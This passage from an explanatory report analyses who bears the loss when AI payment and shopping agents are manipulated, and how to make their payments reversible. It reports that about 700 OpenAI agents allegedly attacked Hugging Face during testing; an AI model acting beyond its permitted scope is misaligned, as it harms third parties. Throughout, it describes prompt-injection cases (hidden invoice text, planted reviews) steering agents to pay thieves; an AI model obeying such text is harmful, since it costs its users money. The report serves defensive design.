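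The landlord is in a better position than Revlon's lenders because the rent was already due. If the exception covers payments of this kind, the result depends on what the landlord had reason to suspect. A $900 payment from an unknown plumber with the reference "copper fittings" should prompt the landlord to ask about it, and a court could treat the landlord as knowing what the answer would have revealed. If the reference gave the tenant's name, the landlord could probably keep the money. The thief can specify the reference in the hidden text, so a careful one would use the tenant's name.

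### Does a real sale bind the customer?

A seller who tricked the agent cannot enforce the sale, but an honest shop may be able to. Suppose again that a planted review leads the agent to buy a poor $900 dishwasher, and the shop delivers it on time. If the contract binds the customer, the shop can keep the money.

American courts would usually start with the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, programs acting for a buyer and a seller can form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did, so the customer can't escape the sale just by showing they never saw the order.

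Section 10 deals with errors. West Virginia's enacted version, *§39A-1-10. Effect of change or error*, lets an individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's program undo the transaction if the program gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The individual must also notify the other side promptly, return what they received and have gained no benefit from it. The rule would help a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 into a shop's ordering program that never shows a confirmation page. The dishwasher's buyer made no such error, because the agent chose the machine.

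Stern and Greenwood read section 10 more generously in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, arguing that customers can reverse a purchase if the shopping agent's provider gave them no way to catch its errors, and that the provider's terms cannot remove this right. This would be a powerful remedy for a manipulated purchase, but it is hard to reconcile with the section's wording. According to the Act's official comment, the rule covers only human errors, and a program's own errors are left mainly to the ordinary law of mistake.

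Another part of section 10 could help a customer who agreed on a security procedure with the shop in advance. If the customer followed the procedure and the shop did not, the customer can avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. For example, a shop might agree to telephone before it accepts a new delivery address. If hidden text changed the address and the shop never called, the customer would have a good argument against paying. A plumber could ask regular suppliers for such an agreement, but a household is unlikely to get one from a large online shop.

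Under the ordinary American law of mistake, as Stern and Greenwood summarize it, a customer can escape a contract because of their own mistake if four conditions hold:

- The mistake concerned a basic assumption behind the contract.
- It had a material effect that hurt the customer.
- The customer did not bear the risk of the mistake.
- The other party knew or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

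The dishwasher's buyer would probably not meet the last condition. The shop had no reason to suspect the review, and selling a mediocre dishwasher at its normal price is not unconscionable. The shop could also argue that people who let software shop for them accept the risk of a bad choice.

A leading case on mistakes by trading programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also supplied most of its buy and sell orders through a program. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program, which lost its access to outside prices. The exchange's software then flagged two traders who had borrowed money as short of collateral and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer. The seller was a program run by B2C2, a trading firm, whose programmer had set it to ask for 10 bitcoin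 per ether when there were too few other orders to base a price on. B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether, when the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

The majority held that the trades were valid contracts and that Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by canceling them. Neither trading party knew about the trades as they happened, so the court considered what the programmer knew from the time of programming until the contract was formed. A sale could be undone if the seller's programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the offer, and designed the program to take advantage of that. The court did not find that B2C2's programmer had done this.

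The court also considered an example much like the dishwasher purchase, in which one person's lie leads a buyer to accept an innocent seller's offer. The lie does not undo the contract with that seller. The planted review is such a lie, so on this reasoning the shop keeps the $900. But a seller who hides instructions to shopping agents in its own listing is not innocent. Neither is a shop that learns about the planted review and leaves it up to attract more agents, because the court also counted what a seller learns between the programming and the sale.

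Courts elsewhere do not have to follow the decision, and it may not extend to AI agents. The programs in *Quoine* were deterministic (they always gave the same output for the same input), and the court relied on this when it looked to the programmer's knowledge. A language model's developer does not decide in advance which dishwasher to buy, so asking what that developer knew about this sale would make little sense. The court's point about an innocent seller depends less on how the buyer's program works.

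The United Nations has proposed rules, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, that explicitly cover less predictable systems. The General Assembly recommended them to governments in December 2024, and UNCITRAL (2025), the UN body that drafted them, published the text with a guide. Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they don't, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected, so the dishwasher order is the customer's.

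Under Article 8, which countries can leave out, the seller cannot rely on the agent's action if the customer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the customer did not expect it. UNCITRAL's guide says that this covers interference by third parties, which would include a prompt injection. The article would protect the customer from a dishonest seller but probably not from an honest one. Even against a dishonest seller, it may become harder to show that the customer could not reasonably have expected the action as more people learn that agents can be tricked.

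A model law has no force until a country enacts it. The European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes legal reforms, adopted its own model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) sets out terms that businesses could put in their contracts. A consumer buying from an ordinary online shop is unlikely to benefit from either text soon, so they will probably have to keep the dishwasher or rely on the shop's return policy.

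### The agent provider's terms

The agent's provider is an obvious defendant because the customer knows who it is and it may have enough money to pay. The law firm Goodwin concludes in a client alert that the American payment statutes do not settle disputes between a customer and an agent's provider. Courts would decide them case by case under general legal principles, based on what the customer said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Goodwin adds that complying with the card networks' rules does not protect a provider from its customers' claims.

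The customer's contract with the provider is usually the provider's terms of service, in which the provider tends to promise little. The terms may make the customer responsible for whatever the agent buys, as OpenAI's do for its agents. They may also cap the provider's liability. If the cap is one year's fees and the customer pays $20 a month, the provider owes at most $240, even if the customer proves that the provider caused the whole $900 loss.

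Many agent providers build on another company's model. Stern and Greenwood found that many model makers' terms place a great deal of liability on the agent provider, some of it unlimited. A small provider that cannot pass losses on to the model maker has a strong reason to pass them to its customers.

Consumer law can override some of these terms. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business that provides a service to a consumer must use reasonable care and skill, and cannot remove that duty by contract. It can cap its liability, but the cap must be fair and no lower than the price of the service. A British household could argue that a provider was careless to let its agent pay £900 to a new account without any check, and that a £240 cap is unfair. A plumber who uses the agent for business would have to rely on a weaker law, under which the main question is whether the provider's standard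 terms are reasonable.

A provider can take reasonable care and still have an agent that sometimes fails. It could point to test results showing that its model resists nearly all known attacks. The customer could reply that every model sometimes fails, so a careful provider would add protection outside the model. An American customer will often have to overcome contract terms that offer the agent "as is", without any promise about its quality. A claim under a state consumer-protection law would be stronger if the provider had advertised that its agent could not be scammed.

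### Negligence and product liability

A customer could also sue the provider for negligence, which normally requires a duty of care, a failure to meet it and a resulting loss. The main obstacle is that courts in the US and the UK often refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss. A homeowner could claim for kitchen damage if a defective agent made a smart oven start a fire, but an agent that sends $900 to a thief causes no injury or property damage. Courts limit claims for financial loss partly because one mistake can cause such losses to a huge number of people, and partly because the parties can divide financial risks in a contract.

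There are exceptions when a defendant has taken on a special responsibility for someone's finances. The customer can argue that a company takes on this responsibility when it offers to pay people's bills. The company can answer that its contract already defines its responsibilities. The customer's argument seems stronger against a company that sells a bill-paying service than against one that sells a general assistant.

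The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects customers to argue that agents were defectively designed, lacked safeguards or came without proper warnings, according to CPI's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). Florida's attorney general has already used this theory in a lawsuit against OpenAI. The firm also notes that conduct that seems careful today may look negligent once the industry settles on standards.

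Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred any company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm on its own. The customer must still establish a valid claim, and the provider can still argue that the thief caused the loss or that the customer set a reckless spending limit.

CPI also describes a case against Workday, which makes human resources software. A court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday's screening tool acted as an agent of the employers that used it. Under that theory, a court may hold the software company liable as well as the business that uses its software. But those claims came from job applicants screened by the tool, whereas the customer with the $900 invoice chose to use the agent and agreed to its terms.

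The European Union's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, and a person injured by a defective product does not have to prove that its maker was careless. It applies to products that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026. However, the directive covers only death and injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, and its introduction says that purely financial loss does not create liability. If hidden text made an agent delete a family's photos and pay a thief €900, the family might get compensation for the photos but not for the €900.

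### The website and the thief's bank

The customer could try to sue the website that published the planted review. In the US, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users write. In the EU, a hosting service is usually not liable for illegal content until it knows about it. A suit against an email service that delivered the fake invoice is even less likely to succeed. A website that wrote the false text itself would not have these protections.

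A website may also argue that the agent was not allowed on the site. In March 2026, a federal court issued a preliminary injunction against a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity, which had been logging in to customers' Amazon accounts at their request. According to CPI, the court found that the agent needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. As of June, the case was before the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. If the ruling stands, a site that bans agents could cite the ban in response to a customer who complains about what an agent read there.

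The thief's bank has the money at first and may be able to see that the account looks suspicious. But the customer is not its client, and American courts are generally reluctant to make a bank protect strangers from its account holders. Studco lost its appeal because the receiving credit union did not actually know that the name and account number didn't match. A customer suing over $900 would probably lose for the same reason, unless someone had already warned the bank about the account.

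The customer's own bank may have a duty to try to get the money back. In Mrs Philipp's case, the UK Supreme Court rejected her main claim but let her pursue a narrower claim that Barclays had waited too long before trying to recall her transfers. To win money on such a claim, a customer has to show that an earlier attempt would probably have succeeded, which is difficult if the thief emptied the account within minutes.

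### Why few customers will sue over $900

A lawyer who charges $300 an hour costs as much as a $900 claim after three hours, and in the US each side normally pays its own lawyer even if it wins. Small-claims court is cheaper because people can usually appear without a lawyer. Suppose filing and delivering the claim costs $100 and the customer has a 25% chance of winning. The claim is worth 0.25 × $900 = $225 on average, which leaves $125 after those costs for many hours of work. If a valid cap limits the award to $240, the claim is worth only $60 on average, less than the $100 spent to file and deliver it.

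Small-claims courts work best when the facts are simple and the defendant is easy to find, such as when a shop refuses a refund it promised. But a claim that a provider designed its agent carelessly may need an expert, and the provider's terms may require private arbitration.

Suing quickly is also expensive. Citibank sued within a week of its mistaken payment, and the trial court promptly barred the lenders' managers from moving the money. Without such an order, a customer could win a judgment against a thief whose account is already empty. Citibank still needed more than two years to win its appeal. A lawsuit that long would not make sense for $900, though it did for Citibank with $500 million at stake.

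Customers could share the costs by suing together. If the same invoice fooled 3,000 agents, a group claim for $2.7 million might interest a law firm. But many companies' terms require individual arbitration and forbid group claims. A provider could also argue that the cases are too different to combine if, for example, one customer let its agent pay only known suppliers and another let its agent pay anyone.

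Public authorities can bring cases that individual customers cannot afford. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over an attack by about 700 of its AI agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents allegedly carried out 17,600 actions over two and a half days during testing. The suit seeks civil penalties and stronger safeguards but does not concern payments.

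Stern and Greenwood suggest that attorneys general might also investigate whether harmful mistakes by shopping agents are unfair or deceptive practices. Penalties alone would not return the $900, so the state would also have to seek repayment for customers. Reporting the loss to the attorney general still costs much less than suing, and many similar complaints could reveal that one invoice had fooled thousands of agents.

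## How can an agent's payments be made reversible?

Few customers will sue over $900, so it matters more whether they can cancel the payment or get it back. A payment can be "reversible" in three ways. Someone can stop it before settlement, so the money never reaches the thief. After settlement, the recipient's bank can return the money if it is still in the account. If nobody can return it, someone can compensate the customer with other money or with a second transaction that offsets the first. Stopping the payment is the most reliable, because getting the money back after settlement depends on the recipient's bank returning it before the thief moves it.

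### Stopping a payment before settlement

A list of approved payees would stop the fake invoice from being paid. The customer records the account numbers of regular suppliers, and the payment software blocks payments to any other account. The agent must be able to read the list but not edit it, because otherwise the hidden text could make the agent add the thief's account first. The list needs account numbers as well as names because the fake invoice carries the real supplier's name.

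However, suppliers do change banks, and a business needs new suppliers. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, an information sheet for banks and fraud victims, advises people never to change payment details without checking with the intended recipient. For an agent, this could mean that only the owner can add an account, and only after calling the supplier on a number that did not come from the invoice.

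Spending limits reduce the loss but don't prevent it. Under a limit of $1,000 per payment, ten fake $900 invoices would cost the customer $9,000. Adding a monthly limit of $2,000 would stop the third invoice and keep the loss to $1,800, but it might also block a real bill.

Requiring the customer's approval above a certain amount has a similar weakness, because a fraudster can ask for slightly less. Asking for approval when a payment is unusual is better. Goodwin's client alert suggests pausing for unusual merchants, atypical amounts and payment rails the customer has not used before. The prompt should also show what is unusual, as in "You have paid this supplier 24 times, but never to this account." A customer asked only "Pay $900 to your regular supplier?" could easily approve without checking the account.

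Confirmation of Payee, the British name check, would flag a payment that pairs the supplier's name with the thief's account number. Banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check since October 2025. But the hidden text could also claim that the supplier is "now trading as Northside Services", and the payment would pass the check if the thief's account were in that name. The payment software should therefore take the name from the customer's own records and stop the payment if the names differ, instead of leaving the agent to interpret the warning.

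Card payments can often be cancelled before the money moves. When a shop authorizes a card, the issuer reserves the $900 but does not send it. The shop captures the payment later, often when it ships the goods, and until then it can cancel the authorization and release the reserved amount. A customer who sees the same evening that the agent has ordered a poor dishwasher may be able to get the shop to cancel, without a refund or a chargeback. This doesn't help against a sham merchant, because only the merchant can cancel and a sham one would capture the money immediately.

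A hold delays a bank transfer. The agent prepares the payment, the software alerts the agent's owner, and the bank sends the money only when the hold ends. Until then, the owner can cancel the payment or release it early. As on a blockchain, escrow helps only if the owner chooses who holds the money, rather than using a party named in the invoice.

Banks can sometimes impose a hold themselves. Under the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024, a UK bank can delay a transfer by up to 72 hours beyond the normal deadline of the next business day. It needs reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer, and it can use the time only to contact the customer or others about the payment. It must normally tell the customer about the delay and the reasons, and it must cover any resulting interest or charges. A routine £900 order from the correct login may give the bank no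 grounds for suspicion, unless the bank notices a familiar supplier's name with an unfamiliar account number.

### How long should a hold last?

A longer hold gives the owner more time to notice a fraud, but it also delays every honest payment. Some invented numbers show how to balance the two. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of an agent's $900 payments is fraudulent, so the expected loss without a hold is $0.90 per payment. Suppose also that the owner notices half of the remaining frauds every 12 hours, and that each hour of delay costs 1 cent in late fees, lost discounts or inconvenience. After a hold of d hours, the owner has still missed a fraction 2^(−d/12) of the frauds. The expected cost per payment, in dollars, is therefore

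0.90 × 2^(−d/12) + 0.01d.

The first hour prevents about 5 cents of fraud and costs 1 cent, so it is well worth having. The benefit then halves every 12 hours. An extra hour prevents about 2.5 cents of fraud after 12 hours, and about 1.3 cents after 24. The hold should end when another hour prevents only as much as it costs:

0.90 × (ln 2 / 12) × 2^(−d/12) = 0.01.

The delay that minimizes the expected cost is about 28.5 hours. It reduces that cost from 90 cents to about 46 cents, of which 17 cents comes from frauds the owner still misses and 29 cents from the delay itself.

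The answer changes a lot with the inputs. Each row of this table changes one of them and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Best hold | Expected cost with no hold | Expected cost with the best hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 hours | $0.90 | $0.46 |
| Fraud in 1 of 50 payments | 80 hours | $18.00 | $0.98 |
| Fraud in 1 of 10,000 payments | No hold | $0.09 | $0.09 |
| Owner notices half the remaining frauds every 2 hours | 10 hours | $0.90 | $0.13 |
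| Owner notices half the remaining frauds every week | No hold | $0.90 | $0.90 |
| Delay costs 10 cents an hour | No hold | $0.90 | $0.90 |

A hold is useless if nobody looks at the payment. With the original fraud rate and delay cost, a hold is worth having only if the owner would notice half of the frauds within about 62 hours. It may not help with the fake invoice, because the owner may learn of the fraud only when the real supplier asks for payment weeks later. An immediate alert to the owner's phone could therefore help more than a longer hold. If the alert cut the time to notice half of the frauds from 12 hours to two, the best hold would be much shorter and the expected cost would fall to 13 cents.

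Holding only the risky payments also reduces the total cost. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 payments go to accounts the customer has never paid before, and the one fraudulent payment is among them. With a fraud rate of 1 in 50, the best hold for those payments is about 80 hours. The total cost is then about $49 per 1,000 payments made, compared with about $459 for holding all 1,000 for 28.5 hours. A 72-hour hold on the same 50 payments would bring the total to about $50. This approach would still miss gift cards ordered from a shop the customer already uses.

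A larger payment calls for a longer hold only if the cost of delay grows more slowly than the payment. The best hold for a $9,000 payment is 28.5 hours, the same as for a $900 one, if delaying it costs ten times as much. If the delay still costs 1 cent an hour, the best hold rises to about 68 hours.

Many bills allow the customer days or weeks to pay, so holding a payment until the due date may cost nothing. An agent that pays a 30-day invoice on the day it arrives gives up time in which the payment could still be cancelled.

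The formula assumes that the owner would eventually notice every fraud and that banks recover nothing once the hold ends. If banks later recovered 16% of the money, as British sending banks did for reimbursable scam claims, the best hold would shorten to about 25.5 hours. The formula also does not account for fraudsters adapting, for example by sending invoices just before a holiday weekend. The method is therefore more useful than the numbers in the table, and a bank could apply it to its own data on how quickly customers report fraud.

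### Asking for the money back

Once a transfer has settled, the customer's bank can ask the recipient's bank to return it. FedNow and RTP, the main US instant payment systems, both have a standard message for this request. The recipient's bank can decline, perhaps because the recipient objects or the account is empty. If it agrees, it sends the money back as a new transfer, and the original payment remains final.

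FedNow also gives banks ways to act earlier. A bank can set its own payment limits and block accounts it has listed as suspicious. The receiving bank can also accept a payment without posting it to the account while it checks a concern. If that bank suspects the thief's account before the $900 becomes available, the thief may never be able to withdraw the money.

SEPA, the system for euro transfers, sets time limits for recall requests. The sending bank normally has 10 business days to recall a duplicate payment or one caused by a technical problem, and 13 months to recall a fraudulent one. The recipient's bank has 15 business days to answer. It may need its customer's consent to return the money, depending on national law and its contract with that customer. A payer can also ask for a transfer back for other reasons, such as a wrong account number, but then the recipient has to agree. A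 thief won't agree, and can empty the account long before the 15 business days are over.

### How often does the money come back?

The best American figures come from the FBI's Recovery Asset Team, which asks banks to freeze money that fraud victims have sent. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), the team handled 3,900 incidents in 2025, in which criminals tried to steal $1.16 billion. Banks froze $679 million of it, or 58%. The FBI's separate figures for domestic transfers show a lower rate than two years earlier:

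| Transfers | Amount at risk | Amount frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic, 2023 | $758 million | $538 million | 71% |
| Domestic, 2025 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| International, 2025 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |

The FBI does not break these rates down by how quickly victims reported the fraud, but officials agree that speed matters. An FBI agent in Salt Lake City called a report within 48 hours ideal, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Scam victims may have a chance to recover stolen money* (2026). FinCEN (2026), the US Treasury's financial intelligence unit, is most likely to recover wire transfers sent abroad if victims report them to law enforcement within 72 hours. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Arizona warns in *US Attorney's Office and FBI Phoenix Highlight Email Scams and Preventive Measures* (2026) that the chance of recovery falls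 substantially with every minute. These statements are too general to give a precise recovery rate for a specific delay, such as six hours.

Some thieves move the money more slowly than these warnings suggest. In August 2025, home buyers wired more than $449,000 to a fraudster who had posed as their attorneys. The buyers told their bank, and the attorneys tried but failed to reach the recipient's bank. When the FBI team asked for a freeze, the full amount was still in the account. In another case, a freeze for one victim helped protect a later one. The team had flagged an account in March 2025 after a fraud on a home buyer in Missouri. When a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account, the recipient's bank recognized the problem and the sending bank recalled the wire.

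The fall in the domestic rate since 2023 may partly reflect less cooperation from banks. Carrick reported in *Banks Scaling Back Voluntary Account Freezes, FBI Official Says* (November 2023) that banks were becoming reluctant to freeze accounts for more than about a week without a warrant. An FBI official attributed 70% of the bureau's domestic recoveries in the previous year to voluntary freezes. Banks have reason to be careful, since a freeze can lock out an innocent customer, and Bank of America had to pay $225 million in 2022 over unlawful freezes. The mix of frauds has also changed. The FBI now sees more account takeovers, some of which involve 50 or more simultaneous transfers to different accounts, which are harder to freeze.

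The 58% figure is not a reliable estimate of a victim's chance of recovering $900, because the average incident in the 2025 figures involved about $298,000 and the FBI asks banks for a freeze only if a case meets its criteria. The FBI encourages people to report losses of any size. However, a fraudster can ask an agent to pay by gift card, payment app or cryptocurrency, and KSL NewsRadio notes that the FBI's team generally cannot recover money sent in these ways.

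Older data are more encouraging about small sums. In *Empirical Analysis of Losses from Business-Email Compromise*, Simpson and Moore studied 7,925 thefts that victims reported to the FBI in 2017. As with the invoice, a fraudster used email to trick a business into paying the wrong account. The thieves got away with money in 49% of attempts to steal $10,000 or less and 62% of those between $100,000 and $1 million. They succeeded in 77% of attempts when the money went to another country and 56% when it stayed in the victim's country. The study has no data on how quickly each victim reported the theft, and payments have become faster since 2017.

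Freezing money also does not guarantee that victims get it back. Since January 2025, FinCEN's program has helped stop more than $268.2 million in stolen funds, of which victims have recovered $157.3 million. The FBI told a congressional committee that it returned $336 million to scam victims in 2025, according to ABC News' *Cyberscams bilk Americans out of billions and few get money back* (2026). That is about 2% of the nearly $18 billion in cyberfraud losses that Americans reported to the FBI that year, although some of the returned money may come from older cases.

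### How software engineers build undo

Programmers worked on a similar problem long before AI agents. A database can usually cancel an unfinished transaction as if it had never begun, but it may have to lock the records involved until the transaction ends, which is impractical if that takes hours. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones. If the series cannot finish, the system runs a compensating transaction for each step already completed.

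Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel but then cannot get a rental car. It compensates by canceling the hotel and then the flight. The airline might keep a $50 fee, so the customer may not end up back where they started. Compensation aims only for an outcome the customer can accept.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to AI agents in *GoEX*. They argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the action in advance. Their system therefore lets an agent act first and gives the user a way to undo the result. For instance, the system can save a copy of an email before the agent deletes it. It can also save a checkpoint for a group of actions instead of storing a separate version of everything after each step.

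Some actions, such as an email sent an hour ago, cannot be undone. For these, Patil and colleagues propose "damage confinement", which means limiting in advance what the agent can do. For example, a user might let an agent read emails but not send them. They also give the example of a user who might tolerate a pizza delivered to the wrong address but not want an agent to deal with their bank at all, which suggests that payments need confinement too. Spending limits and lists of approved payees are less drastic forms of confinement because they let the agent pay but limit the possible loss.

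Newer systems automate more of the recovery. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) logs everything an agent does and pairs each action with one that reverses it, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". If a step fails, the system retries it and then looks for an alternative. If both fail, it works back through the log and reverses the earlier steps. In tests, RAC did at least 1.5 times better on time and computation than methods in which a language model plans the recovery. According to *POLAR* (2026), another system, STRATUS, keeps a stack of completed actions for a separate "undo agent" to reverse. *POLAR* itself tries to block actions that look too hard to reverse.

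These designs fit technical failures better than fraud. Robust Agent Compensation starts its recovery when it detects an error, but a payment to a thief usually completes without an error. A developer can add a prompt that looks for errors in meaning, though the text that fooled the agent might fool that check too. The system also assumes that any action it can't find a way to reverse has no side effects, which Perera and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. For payments, it is much safer to assume the opposite. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) does this by requiring explicit authorization for any action that cannot be compensated.

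*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes: those with no effect, those the agent can restore exactly, those it can compensate at a known cost, those that are hard to recover from, and those that are irreversible. An action's class can depend on its details as well as its type. A $900 payment to a shop that gives full refunds might count as compensable, while an instant transfer to a new account would be hard to recover because another bank has to help. A payment in ether, which no issuer can freeze, would normally be irreversible. An agent could then pay the shop on its own but ask its owner before making the other two payments.

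### When undo fails

Reversal fails most clearly when the thief has withdrawn the money. The customer's software can record a $900 payment as "reversed", and the bank can send a return request, but neither step recovers the money if the thief's account is empty.

When the agent has bought from an honest shop, undoing the purchase costs more once the goods have shipped. The shop loses little if the customer cancels the dishwasher order before then. After delivery, someone has to pay to send the dishwasher back, and the shop may have to sell it as used. With an $80 delivery charge and a 10% restocking fee, the customer would get back $730 of the $900. If hidden text changed the delivery address, it may be impossible to return the machine.

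Restoring an earlier state can also erase legitimate changes made since then. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with files that a person had edited after an agent changed them. Restoring the whole file from a saved copy removed the agent's mistake but erased the person's work in every test. A more careful method kept the person's work when it was in a separate paragraph, and left the decision to a human when both edits affected the same line. Similarly, if an innocent landlord has already used the $900 to pay a builder, taking it back moves the loss to the landlord, who relied on the payment.

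*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's context, which developers can always roll back, and its effects on the outside world, which they can reverse only in part. If developers restore an agent to its state before it paid a bill, the agent has no record of the payment and may pay again. A unique number on each payment order can prevent this, provided the bank won't process the same number twice.

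The agent may also have saved the thief's account number as the supplier's new details. If so, even after the $900 is recovered, the agent would send the thief the payment for the supplier's next real invoice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, recommends linking each outside action, such as a payment, to the records that justified it. The customer could then find every payment that relied on the false account number. Such tools are still rare in research; only 27 of the 435 works surveyed offered any way to roll back.

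### What reversibility costs

Holding payments slows down commerce for sellers as well as customers. If a customer holds a payment for 72 hours, a supplier that waits for the money before shipping will send the parts three days later. The delay cost in the formula should therefore include the seller's costs as well as the customer's. The owner should be able to release a payment early, because a plumber with a flooded kitchen to fix may be willing to pay a good deal to avoid even an hour's delay. The agent should not have that power, because an attacker would use the hidden text to instruct it to release the payment.

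Approvals take up the owner's time and attention. Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often different rules would interrupt people, using 2,158 recorded runs of agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 1,209 runs without an attack, their main rule would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Of the 770 harmless tasks the agents completed, only 119 would have needed no approval. A rule that covered only high-severity actions would have required approval 1,087 times, but it caught only 9 of the 29 attacks that the researchers could link to a particular action, while the main rule caught all 29. Much of that advantage came from treating visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data, so the result is weak evidence about payments.

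People who see too many prompts may start approving them without reading. Suppose an agent makes 40 payments a month and 1 in 1,000 is fraudulent. An owner asked to approve every payment will see about one fraud every two years, among roughly 1,000 requests, and could easily miss it. If only two payments a month go to new accounts, and these include all the frauds, asking only about new accounts makes one request in 50 fraudulent. The owner is also much more likely to read two prompts a month than 40. Goodwin's alert says that having customers review the merchant's terms before each purchase would similarly reduce risk but make the product less attractive.

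Buyers can also abuse a right to reverse payments. A customer who regrets buying the dishwasher could falsely claim that a planted review had tricked the agent. Goodwin warns merchants of a similar problem with card disputes, where a customer who dislikes the agent's choice has an incentive to describe it as a failed delivery. If 1% of buyers kept a $900 product and got their money back with a false claim, sellers would lose an average of $9 per sale. That is ten times the 90-cent expected fraud loss in the hold example, and sellers would probably pass much of the loss on to buyers through higher prices.

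The opportunity for abuse depends on when the buyer can cancel. A buyer who cancels before the goods ship gets nothing for free, although some might order from several shops and cancel all but one order. After delivery, the seller can require the buyer to return the goods before cancelling. Buyers can use services and digital products but cannot give them back, so sellers have good reason to provide these only after the hold ends.

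## How can anyone prove that the agent was manipulated?

A customer whose agent was tricked and a customer who falsely claims this happened can tell the bank the same story. To distinguish between them, someone has to find out what the agent read, but each company involved holds only part of the record.

With the $900 invoice, neither the bank nor a merchant would have seen the hidden text. The customer may still have the email, but a planted review on a website could be gone by the time anyone looks. The agent provider may be the only party that has the text the agent extracted and a log of what it did next.

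Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a customer who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop has a record of the order, the agent provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction.

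### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced.

| Claim | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|
| US household, bank transfer | The bank must prove that the customer authorized the transfer |
| US credit card | The issuer must prove that the use was authorized, or that it can charge the customer up to $50 |
| US business, bank transfer | The bank must prove that it followed a reasonable security procedure; the business must then prove that the order came neither from someone it had entrusted with payments nor through a source it controlled |
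| UK bank payment | The bank must prove that it authenticated and recorded the payment correctly, and must support any accusation of fraud or gross negligence |
| Lawsuit against the agent provider | The customer must prove that the provider broke a duty and caused the loss |

The bank's burden of proof does little to help a US household if a court adopts the furnished-access reading of Regulation E, because the bank can easily show that the customer gave the agent a login. If the court rejects that reading, the bank would have to show that no fraudster initiated the payment, which is difficult without the agent's logs.

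In practice, the customer still needs some evidence, because the bank makes the first decision. A customer who says only "my agent was tricked" gives the bank little reason to doubt a valid login. In a lawsuit against the provider, the customer has to prove the case with records the provider holds and may not release without a court order.

### How AP2 records a purchase

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. AP2 is an open standard for mandates, which are signed records of what a customer allowed an agent to buy. A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved a document and that nobody has changed it since.

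The standard has two types of mandate. The Checkout Mandate goes to the merchant and contains the merchant's signed list of items and prices. The Payment Mandate goes to the companies that handle the payment and lists the payee, the amount and the card or account. Both include the same hash, a short code computed from the merchant's signed checkout. If anyone changes the cart, the hash no longer matches, so nobody can use the Payment Mandate for a different cart.

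AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out these steps for a customer who is present at the purchase:

1. The agent assembles a cart, and the merchant signs it.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary code controls without a language model.
3. The customer reviews and approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them.
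4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which checks it and issues a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the cart it signed. The merchant's payment processor checks the payment.
6. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

A customer who will be absent at the time of purchase signs "open" mandates in advance, which contain limits instead of a finished cart. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the limits can cover merchants, items, payees, amounts, dates and a total budget. Each open mandate also names the agent's public key, so no other agent can use it. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs the final, "closed" mandates with its own key, and the merchant and payment companies check them against the limits. If a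 company cannot check a limit, it can ask the customer to approve the purchase directly.

In one version of AP2, the signature comes from the agent provider rather than from the customer's own key. The provider signs after its app has obtained the customer's approval, so in a dispute between the two, the signature is only the provider's own statement that the customer approved.

An open mandate can include a list of approved payees, which would have stopped the $900 payment. A mandate with only a $1,000 limit would have helped the bank argue that the customer authorized the payment. Many invoice payments will have no mandate for now, because AP2 started with card payments and its documentation still lists real-time bank transfers as planned.

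### Visa's and Mastercard's versions

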